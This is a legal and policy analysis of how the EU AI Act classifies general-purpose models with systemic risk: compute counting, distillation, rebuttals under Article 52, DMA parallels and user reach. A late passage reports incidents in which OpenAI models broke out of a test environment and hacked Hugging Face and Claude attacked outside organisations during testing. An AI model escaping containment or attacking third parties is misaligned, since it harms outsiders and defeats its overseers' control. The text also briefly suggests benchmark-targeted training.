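According to DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. V4-Flash roughly matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in reasoning when it could think for longer, but was weaker on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. It is the clearest example of how extra computation at the time of use can make up for a small training run.

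CAISI (2026), the AI testing centre at NIST, was less impressed. It tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. These are some of the results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
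| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4-Pro comes close on the first three tests, which are public and widely used. It is far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions CAISI drew from non-public sets. DeepSeek may have trained the model to do well on the well-known tests, or those tests may have become too easy to separate strong models.

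CAISI also combines its test results into one scale, on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

V4-Pro therefore did not match the best model of spring 2026 overall, but it matched a leading model from the previous summer and beat Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics. Whether it had high-impact capabilities depends on which models it is compared with and whether one strong skill is enough.

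### What counts towards the 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but its exceptions mean that the rules affect each technique differently:

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded data | Yes |
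| Generating the model's own attempts in reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which grades another model's answers | No |
| Answering users' questions after release | No |

Better algorithms and data need no exception, because they reduce the number of operations.

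*Beyond Training* cites four techniques for reaching frontier capability below the threshold. Three build on existing models, by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components or enlarging a model. A developer that reuses weights in these ways must add the compute used to train them, so a large earlier training run still counts. The fourth is heavy computation when the model is used, none of which counts toward the threshold.

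Distillation escapes in large part. Take an invented teacher with 200 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. It writes 1 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters, which trains on 20 trillion tokens in all:

- Training the teacher: 6 × (200 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- Writing the student's data: 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

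The provider counts only the last two, which add up to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the threshold. Including the teacher's training would bring the total to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the provider published the trillion tokens, it could apparently also leave out the compute used to generate them.

The teacher may also belong to a competitor. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI suggests that one of them, MiniMax, may have obtained 100 billion tokens. For a teacher of the size in the example, generating them would take 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of the threshold. The student's developer would have to guess this figure without knowing the teacher's size, but even a tenfold error would rarely change whether the student crosses the threshold.

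The exception for teacher models is practical because one teacher can have thousands of students. If the teacher's full training compute counted towards each of them, the Act would presume that even models small enough to run on a phone have high-impact capabilities. Erben and colleagues add that nobody knows how to work out what share of a teacher's compute to attribute to a student. They would also exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

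These rules could make a large difference for V4-Pro. DeepSeek first used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, then trained a single model to imitate the experts. If the experts are teachers, their training compute doesn't count. The Commission might reply that they are only stages in the development of one model, but its exception applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which favours DeepSeek.

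The difference could decide whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold. If post-training took about 20% of its compute, as with DeepSeek-R1, and all of it counted, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the experts' compute did not count, the rest of post-training could use up to 3 × 10^23 FLOP before the model reached the threshold. Each token in the final distillation takes about 10 operations per parameter: 2 for the student to generate it, 2 for a teacher to evaluate it and 6 to train the student on it. At that rate, 3 × 10^23 FLOP would cover about 600 billion tokens. The pre-training formula is off by several per cent for some models, so these figures cannot establish whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold.

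Erben and colleagues defend not counting the computation a model uses when it runs, because the companies and people who use the model decide how much to use. This is less convincing for reasoning models, because their providers train them to think at length and offer the highest reasoning setting as part of the product. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the threshold may miss the real source of these models' abilities unless someone stretches the phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far".

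### Classification without notification

Under Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act and paragraph 27 of the European Commission's Guidelines, the extra duties apply as soon as a model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Yet its provider apparently doesn't have to notify the Commission, because footnote 6 of the Guidelines includes only compute-based triggers for notification.

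Paragraph 45 of the Guidelines is hard to reconcile with footnote 6. Under paragraph 45, a provider is in breach if its model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) and it fails to notify the Commission. That condition concerns capabilities, so on a literal reading the provider of an efficient frontier model could be fined for not sending a notification that, according to footnote 6, isn't required. The Commission probably meant only models above the threshold. But the Guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, which could decide that the duty to notify covers every model that meets the condition.

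The provider also has no official benchmark to check its model against. If "most advanced" covered models up to six months behind the leader, V4-Pro would qualify under DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months but not under CAISI's estimate of eight. A provider above the threshold can present its case with its notification and get a reasoned decision, but the Guidelines offer no such procedure to a provider with nothing to notify.

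*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that Article 51 applies only if a model also exhibits systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). This reading would narrow the gap, because an efficient model would not enter the upper tier on its capabilities alone. But Article 51(1)(a) does not mention this requirement, and the provider would face a second difficult question without help, namely whether its model exhibits systemic risk.

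In practice, a company whose model is below the threshold is likely to assume that the extra duties do not apply. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicted in early 2025 that the compute figure would work as a cutoff rather than a presumption, because the AI Office has few staff and needs a simple way to choose which models to examine. Footnote 6 has made this outcome more likely.

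### Whether designation fills the gap

Defenders of the threshold reply that the Commission can designate a strong model that the presumption misses, including after an alert from the scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this argument to ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. It relies partly on the model's unusual inputs and outputs, which the Commission can consider under Annex XIII. However, ESM3 would first have to qualify as a general-purpose model, which is doubtful because it is so specialised.

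The reply is fairly strong for well-known models. Developers advertise good results, and outside testers examine prominent releases within weeks, as CAISI did with V4-Pro, so the panel would not need a notification to learn that such a model exists. Designation also gives the provider a decision with reasons and a clear date, which Article 51(1)(a) does not.

However, the Commission can normally designate an efficient model only after seeing what it can do. If the provider has released the weights by then, other people will already have copies. The provider can still test the model and report incidents, but it can no longer prevent theft of the weights or fix a danger before release.

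Designation is also a poor way to find models that attract little attention. If a company supplied an efficient model to a few business customers and published no scores, the panel would have little basis for an alert.

It is also unclear whether a provider has duties before designation. Designation imposes duties only from the date of the decision, but if the model already matched the frontier, Article 51(1)(a) had imposed the same duties earlier. A provider could reasonably cite the designation as evidence that it had no duties until then. The Commission could remove much of this uncertainty with a delegated act that added a benchmark score as a trigger for notification. Until such an act exists, footnote 6 limits the triggers to compute.

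## How the Commission applies the test and how a provider can contest it

Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so providers have to plan according to its interpretation of the capability test. The Guidelines contain that interpretation and the fullest account of how a provider can argue that its model should not be classified as a model with systemic risk.

### The standing of the Guidelines

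The Guidelines do not bind providers, so a company does not break the law just by departing from them. But the European Commission follows them when enforcing the Act, so the company risks being designated or fined. It could then ask the EU courts to annul the decision, and the Court of Justice would have the final say on what the Act means.

Some paragraphs of the Commission's guidelines only repeat rules in the Act, such as the two-week deadline for notification, and a provider that ignores those rules breaks the law. In other paragraphs, the Commission fills gaps in the Act. For instance, the Act contains no rule on when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, so a court could replace the Commission's answer with its own.

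The Commission says it will assess each case individually. It may also amend or withdraw the Guidelines as technology changes or as courts interpret the Act.

### One model, many versions

The Commission treats all versions of a model that come from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider releases them under different names or pays someone else to make the changes. It takes this broad view because common techniques, such as merging the parameters of several versions, make it hard to distinguish one model from another.

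Training compute therefore adds up across versions. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning before release. A year later it adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the company must notify the Commission about a model it has been selling for a year. If it had instead trained a new model from scratch with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the count would have restarted from zero and both models would have stayed below the threshold.

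A provider can shrink a large model by deleting some of its parameters and retraining the rest. The smaller model still comes from the original pre-training run, so on the Commission's view it seems to share the large model's classification, even if it is far less capable.

In July 2026 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, accepted a similarly broad grouping under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the law on dominant online platforms. It upheld the Commission's decision to treat Apple's App Stores for different devices as one service, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The court relied on the stores' shared purpose of connecting developers with users. The Commission groups AI models by shared training rather than by purpose, so the ruling only loosely supports its approach.

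### Companies that modify someone else's model

When another company modifies a model, the Commission considers that company the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission also presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities and expects the new provider to send a notification.

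Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Another company could therefore use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, even though that exceeds the 10^25 threshold. The Commission set the limit relative to the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit, but expects more to in future.

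If the second company does not know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, when the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it does not. For an original trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, this fallback is one-thirtieth of the limit that would apply if the company knew the figure. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can thus lower the limit for companies that build on its model.

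The rule also leaves a gap just below the compute threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the second company does not become a provider. Because the first company did not do the extra training, apparently nobody has to notify the Commission. The first company would have had to notify it if it had done the same training itself.

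The main weakness of the one-third figure is that modifications that use little compute can have large effects. In an experiment that Erben and colleagues described, extra training with about 2% of the original compute raised a school mathematics score by 23 percentage points. Since the figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat such a change as significant, but a company that relied on it would have good reason to complain.

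### What a provider has to file

A provider contests the presumption in the same notification that reports its compute. The provider must give its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it made the estimate.

Under Article 52(2), a provider may submit with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but still presents no systemic risk.

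A provider that denies high-impact capabilities should include the information it has about what the model can do or probably will do. If the model is not finished, this means forecast benchmark results, for example from a scaling analysis, in which a developer trains small versions and extrapolates from their scores. The Commission also strongly advises providers to submit anything else that affects capability:

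- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the amount of training data, and how the provider selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the tools the provider expects the model to use, and how much text it can take in at once

If the notification is due before training begins, the provider has to make its case with forecasts, which are weaker evidence than it will have later.

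### How the Commission decides

The Commission asks whether the provider's arguments are well supported and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and it expects that level to change. It also considers the model's actual or forecast benchmark scores and how far its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has an easier case than one whose model used 3 × 10^26, but the Commission doesn't specify how much stronger the second provider's evidence would have to be.

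Giving weight to how far a model exceeds the threshold makes sense as long as more compute means more capability. But the Commission then uses training compute twice, once to establish the presumption and again to judge the evidence against it. A provider that wasted a huge amount of compute on a mediocre model would face a heavier burden than one that barely crossed the threshold, even though its model might be no better.

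Existing or planned safety measures do not help a provider leave the upper tier. The Commission reasons that the risks remain and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing them. Otherwise, a provider could escape Article 55 by installing a filter against requests for help with weapons, and that article would no longer require it to keep the filter working. A provider in the upper tier can still count such a filter towards its compliance.

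This leaves little room to argue that a model has frontier capabilities but no systemic risk. The Commission accepts that such models may exist but gives no example. The most promising candidate is probably a model that never learned the dangerous skills, because this is a characteristic of the model itself.

Filing arguments does not suspend the extra duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file, except for other companies' secrets. The final decision must give reasons, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. The Commission has no deadline for deciding, so a provider could have to meet the full duties for months while it waits.

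If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, it confirms that the model has systemic risk. If it accepts them, the provider is free of the extra duties from the day it learns of the decision, but the duties it had until then still stand. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it discovers that its information was wrong or incomplete, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission can also designate the model later on other grounds.

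### The same phrase in the Digital Markets Act

The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52(2) of the AI Act. The Commission's phrase closely follows Article 3(5) of the DMA, which lets large platforms contest their status as "gatekeepers". Under the DMA, a company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for size and number of users. It can avoid the label by showing that it lacks the market position that meeting the thresholds implies.

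ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to do this in 2023. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million, and ByteDance was worth more than the required €75 billion. According to the *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), the company did not dispute these figures but argued that they gave a false picture because, for example, most of its value came from China and its EU turnover was low.

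The Commission rejected these arguments without opening an investigation, and the General Court upheld its decision in July 2024. Under the ruling, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's little piece of heaven*, a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in doubt. ByteDance's low EU turnover did not meet that standard, according to a press release from the EU Court of Justice.

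ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. It was the first challenge to a gatekeeper designation to reach that court, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). ByteDance told the judges that it only had to "call into question" its status, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*).

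On 15 October, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court, proposed dismissing the appeal (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). Biondi would keep the General Court's standard and says it requires "genuinely compelling" arguments with no easily identifiable weaknesses. That is more than the doubts ByteDance wanted to be enough, but less than certainty. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the Court, which had not ruled when Schrepel wrote on 19 October.

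If the Court adopts this reading, the Commission will probably cite it in AI cases. The two laws use nearly the same words for what a company must file: "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is, "exceptionally", outside the class. But the procedures differ:

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of "manifestly" | The law itself | The Commission's Guidelines |
| Duties while the Commission decides | None until designation | All the extra duties |
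| If the arguments meet the standard | The case can go to a full investigation | The model leaves the upper tier |
| If they fail | The company becomes a gatekeeper | The model stays in the upper tier |

Under the DMA, the standard only determines whether a company's arguments warrant an investigation. On Biondi's reading, the Commission must open one if the arguments meet the standard, but it may still designate the company afterwards. The AI Act has no such second stage, so the Commission has to make its decision based on the provider's arguments.

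This difference could help either side. A provider could argue for a lower standard because it has no investigation in which to complete its evidence, while the Commission could argue for a higher one because a successful challenge removes the model from the upper tier immediately. The Commission could also point out that Article 52(2) requires a provider to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which sounds harder than calling a presumption into question.

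The provider has the better argument on the word "exceptionally". The General Court used it to explain the DMA standard, and Schrepel notes that Biondi called this choice "unfortunate". The word fits the compute threshold even less well. Kumar and Manning forecast that about three times as many new models will exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2028 as will come near the largest training run. If most models covered by the presumption trail the frontier, successful rebuttals should be common, and the Commission could not reasonably treat them as exceptional.

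Biondi would also require companies to submit all their evidence with the notification. If this rule were applied to the AI Act, a provider that had filed a forecast might be unable to add the finished model's actual scores later. The provider could comment on the draft decision, but it is unclear whether it could include new test results. A strict rule makes more sense for platforms, which already know their turnover and user numbers when they notify, than for a provider whose model does not yet exist.

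The ByteDance case also shows how slowly courts settle such questions. More than three years after the Commission's September 2023 decision, the company still had no final judgment. An AI provider that sued over a rejection might win only after its model was obsolete.

### An invented case at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

A hypothetical European company plans its first large model, with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Pre-training will take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company expects to need another 2 × 10^24 for post-training and synthetic data. It reserves the chips in January 2027, which gives it two weeks to notify the Commission that it expects the model to take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

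With the permitted error of 30%, the true figure could be as low as 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. The company must still notify, because its best estimate is above the threshold.

The company believes that the model will trail the leaders, so it includes a scaling analysis. It has trained two small versions with the same methods, including post-training, and tested them on ten difficult benchmarks:

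| Model | Training compute | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small version | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 34% |
| Medium version | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 43% |
| Planned model (forecast) | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 52% |
| Weakest model in the leading group | Not published | 74% |
| Best model | Not published | 86% |

Each tenfold increase in compute has added nine points, which gives the forecast of 52%. Even if the forecast is six points too low, the planned model will be 16 points behind the weakest model in the leading group. At nine points per tenfold increase, the company would need about 280 times as much compute to reach 74%:

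(74 − 52) / 9 ≈ 2.44, and 10^2.44 ≈ 280

That would be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly four times the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. The planned model's compute is only 40% above the threshold and about 1.4% of GPT-6 Astra's. The Commission considers the size of the excess, so this should also favour the company.

The Commission would look for weaknesses. Two small models are weak evidence of a trend, and progress could speed up on some tasks. The small versions may have had less time to reason than the leading models. The average might also hide an outstanding score in one subject, such as virology. The company could answer these objections in advance by training more small versions, giving every model the same range of token budgets and reporting each subject separately.

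With that evidence, the company should win if the Commission compares the model's overall ability with that of a group of models near today's frontier. It could lose if the Commission uses an old reference model such as GPT-4o, or treats one strong skill as enough to show high-impact capabilities. The Commission has not said which approach it will take on either point, so the company cannot know how strong its case is, even with careful tests.

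If training meanwhile runs at a steady pace for 100 days, the model crosses 10^25 FLOP on about day 71. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the compute threshold, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Guidelines. The Guidelines themselves refer to when the model meets the capability condition, which is odd because a model may never meet it. The Commission also expects providers to assess risk throughout a lifecycle that starts with pre-training, so the cautious choice is to begin the work on the first day of training.

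If the Commission accepts the arguments on day 150, the company can stop the extra work, though it still has the ordinary duties of Article 53. If a later round of reinforcement learning lifts the model's score from 52% to 72%, the forecast behind the acceptance no longer holds, and the company must notify the Commission again.

### Whether an overtaken model can leave later

The Act has no clear procedure for removing a model from the upper tier if it was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind.

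Article 52(5) lets a provider ask the Commission to reassess a model only if the Commission designated it under Article 52(4). The provider can apply from six months after the designation, giving new reasons that have arisen since, and can apply again every six months if the Commission refuses. Providers have no such right for models classified through the compute presumption. They apparently also lack it for models that the Commission designated because the provider failed to notify, since those designations are made under Article 52(1).

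Oddly, a model that the Commission designated individually can lose its systemic-risk classification when it falls behind the most advanced models, but a model classified automatically under the compute threshold cannot, even though the Commission itself calls that threshold an imperfect proxy. The Guidelines also provide for reversing an acceptance of a provider's arguments when the facts change, but not for reversing a rejection.

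A provider whose model has been overtaken could try three options. It could rely on the word "has" in Article 51(1)(a) and treat the model as having automatically left the systemic-risk category, but the compute presumption would still apply, so it would be acting at its own risk. It could file a fresh notification with new evidence, although the Act ties notification to meeting the threshold, which happens once. Or it could ask the Commission to reopen its earlier decision. The Guidelines do not rule this out, but the Commission could decline, and the provider would then have to persuade a court that the refusal was wrong.

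Providers of models released before August 2025 may find it easier to contest the presumption. The transition period to August 2027 seems to cover the duty to notify. If it does, Meta could notify Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2027 and compare it with models three years newer. A company that released a similar model in September 2025 had to notify at once and compare it with models much closer to it in capability.

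The Commission may have chosen not to offer reassessment to everyone because, if all providers could apply every six months, the AI Office would have to keep re-examining dozens of old models. But the Commission could reduce that work by publishing a regularly updated reference score, so that providers applied only when their models had clearly fallen below it.

### Practice up to December 2026

The Commission has had the power to designate models and rule on rebuttals for sixteen months, but no decision of either kind appears to be public. Under Article 52(6), the Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets, but it does not seem to have published one.

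The AI Office must nevertheless have some idea of which models belong on the list. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests to providers of systemic-risk models included additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

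The lack of known rebuttals has several possible explanations. The companies with the best models have no grounds for a rebuttal, and those with older models can wait until 2027. Others may have filed arguments in confidence or decided that a public dispute about how far they trail their competitors would hurt their business. Without published decisions, a company preparing a rebuttal cannot learn from earlier cases.

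The August requests concerned how providers carry out their duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission was asking how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

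Two incidents from the summer have since become the main test of the Commission's powers. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organisations during testing. Asked about the OpenAI incident, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

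Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

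The dispute will likely be over whether the Act covers a model during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to the incidents, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

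Under the one-model view, the Commission could treat a model under test as the same model as one already on sale if both came from the same pre-training run. It could then argue that the research exclusion had ended with the first sale. The companies would have a much stronger defence if the model came from a new run and had never reached the market.

The European Commission had not revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) by May 2026, when their web page still offered only the July 2025 text. The Commission has promised to consider its enforcement experience when it reviews the Guidelines, so the investigations could lead it to clarify when a model that is still being tested falls within the Act.

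## Whether wide use is enough without frontier capability

A model two years behind the frontier may still be used for customer service by thousands of companies because it is cheap and works well enough. It fails the capability test, and if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the compute presumption doesn't cover it either. The Commission could then place it in the upper tier only by designating it, and experts disagree about whether wide use alone would justify that.

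### What the Commission has to find

Article 51(1)(b), as given on the European Commission's page, covers a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". Point (a) sets out high-impact capabilities but mentions no impact, so it is unclear which impact a designated model has to equal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Guidelines says it is the impact of the most advanced models. This is an awkward standard because a restricted frontier model with a few dozen customers may affect the market less than an old model inside a popular app.

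The Commission must take into account the seven criteria of Annex XIII, which appear on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page:

| Point | Criterion | Figure in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | None |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | None |
| (c) | Training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy that training took | None |
| (d) | Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | None |
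| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability, tools and the ability to learn new tasks | None |
| (f) | High impact on the internal market due to reach | Presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | None |

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) states that it is unclear what would lead the Commission to find high-impact capabilities, apart from business users and parameter count. The annex also doesn't specify how many parameters are enough.

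 The annex is vaguer still, because it doesn't specify how many parameters are enough either.

The 10,000-user presumption is much weaker than the compute presumption. A model above 10^25 FLOP enters the upper tier unless its provider successfully objects. At 10,000 business users, the provider doesn't have to notify anyone, and the Commission presumes only that the model has a high impact on the internal market. The Commission must still weigh the other criteria in an "overall assessment" (recital 111) and then decide whether the model belongs in the upper tier.

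The wording of point (f) is also ambiguous. A provider has "made available" its model to a business that registered but never used it. The annex doesn't define "registered", and it is unclear whether customers of a cloud company that resells the model count.

### The legal dispute

The argument that reach alone is enough runs as follows:

1. Article 51(1)(b) covers "capabilities or an impact", so an equivalent impact is sufficient.
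2. If the model also needed frontier capabilities, it would already qualify under Article 51(1)(a), and the words "or an impact" would add nothing.
3. Annex XIII treats reach as a source of impact.
4. Under recital 111, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".
5. The Commission may therefore designate a widely used model, whatever its capabilities.

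The European Commission seemed to accept this in questions and answers that predate the Guidelines. It wrote that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risk "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". (Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps.)

The opposing argument starts from the definition of systemic risk:

1. The upper tier is for models with systemic risk.
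2. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.
3. Only models that match the most advanced ones have those capabilities.
4. Reach appears in the definition only as one way in which such a risk can affect the market.
5. A widely used model without frontier capabilities therefore presents no systemic risk in the Act's sense, and the Commission cannot designate it.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reads the Act this way but calls the link to the most advanced models a "conceptual error". It argues that weaker models can also do serious harm on a large scale, citing image models well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures.

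The European Commission's Guidelines mostly support the view that wide use is not enough. They describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and they let a provider prove that its model poses no systemic risk by proving that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The same reasoning would apply to a model with 100 million users. But the Commission also reserves the right to designate a model under Annex XIII after accepting such proof. A change in the model's capabilities would already require a new notification, so this right is most useful if a model can qualify on other grounds, such as reach.

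The drafting history also suggests that reach alone is not enough, because negotiators dropped it as an independent ground and kept the 10,000-user figure only in the annex. But they may have done so only because they wanted the Commission to decide each case individually.

### What each side does with the other's text

One way people who think wide reach is enough can deal with Article 3(65) is to read "specific to" loosely, so that it covers risks from abilities that the most advanced models share with weaker ones, such as writing text. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* rejects this reading. The Act uses benchmarks and compute to identify high-impact capabilities, which would make little sense if nearly every model had them.

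Alternatively, those who think wide use is enough can argue that Article 51 alone decides which models enter the systemic-risk tier, while Article 3(65) describes the risks their providers must look for. This reading fits the structure of Article 51, but it would oddly require the provider of a widely used, mediocre model to assess and reduce risks specific to capabilities the model lacks, so the provider would have almost nothing to do.

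Opponents of the view that wide use is enough can discount recital 111, since recitals create no duties and this one also states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". They cannot discount the words "or an impact" in the article itself, but they could read "impact" as how much harm a model can do rather than how many people use it. A model slightly behind the frontier might, with good tools and enough autonomy, do as much damage as a frontier model. Annex XIII supports this reading by listing tools and autonomy, but it also lists reach separately, with its own presumption.

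The argument that wide use is enough is stronger on whether the Commission has the power to designate a model, because the binding text contains the word "or" and the opposing reading would make that word nearly redundant. The objection is more persuasive about what designation would achieve. The Commission would therefore be safest designating a model that is both close to the frontier and very widely used, and naming a risk that the model's capabilities make worse.

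### The JRC study's case for counting reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the external JRC studies, argues that the Act allows the Commission to consider reach alongside other factors. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, for example by typing a question, uploading a document or calling the model from a program. Someone who reads an AI-written article or has an email blocked by an AI spam filter does not count. If such people counted, every internet user would be within reach of the major models.

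Their main concern is bias. A chat assistant influences what its users read about a subject and how that subject is framed. The effect on each person may be small, but it can add up across millions. A model might argue against AI regulation whenever asked about it, fall back on gender stereotypes when writing stories, treat American customs as normal everywhere, or repeat false claims about climate change. None of this requires frontier capabilities, since any reasonably capable language model can be biased.

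Röttger and colleagues concede that these harms are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, and that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". But they argue that the harms are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophes are. Bias also causes harm through ordinary use, without anyone intending it.

The argument is plausible, but the study does not measure how far any model has changed its users' opinions. The argument also fits Article 3(65) poorly. If a risk counts as "specific" only when frontier capabilities create it or make it substantially worse, a bias that weak and strong models share does not qualify. Article 3(65) also requires a significant impact on the Union market, which is hard to show for a gradual change in opinion. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* would interpret "market"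 broadly enough to include fundamental rights, though it admits the wording does not settle the matter.

The definition of reach also leaves out some people affected by a model's bias. If a newspaper's staff use a biased model to write articles, the study counts the staff but not the readers.

### How to count a model's users

The study proposes a different count for each way of using a model:

- For apps and websites with accounts, the number of registered users who send a model more than a set number of requests in a month.
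- For those without accounts, the number of internet addresses that do so. This is less exact, because one person may use several addresses.
- For application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software calls the model, the number of customers who make more than a set number of requests.

Counting API keys or requests would not show the number of users, because one customer can create many keys and send millions of requests. But an API customer may also run an app with a million users, so the app's operator would report its users too. The Commission would then add up the figures for each model.

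Röttger and colleagues reject two easier ways of counting a model's monthly users in the EU. Surveys fail because people know that they use ChatGPT but rarely know which model answers them. Public signs of popularity, such as downloads, news coverage and internet searches, do not show how many people use the model.

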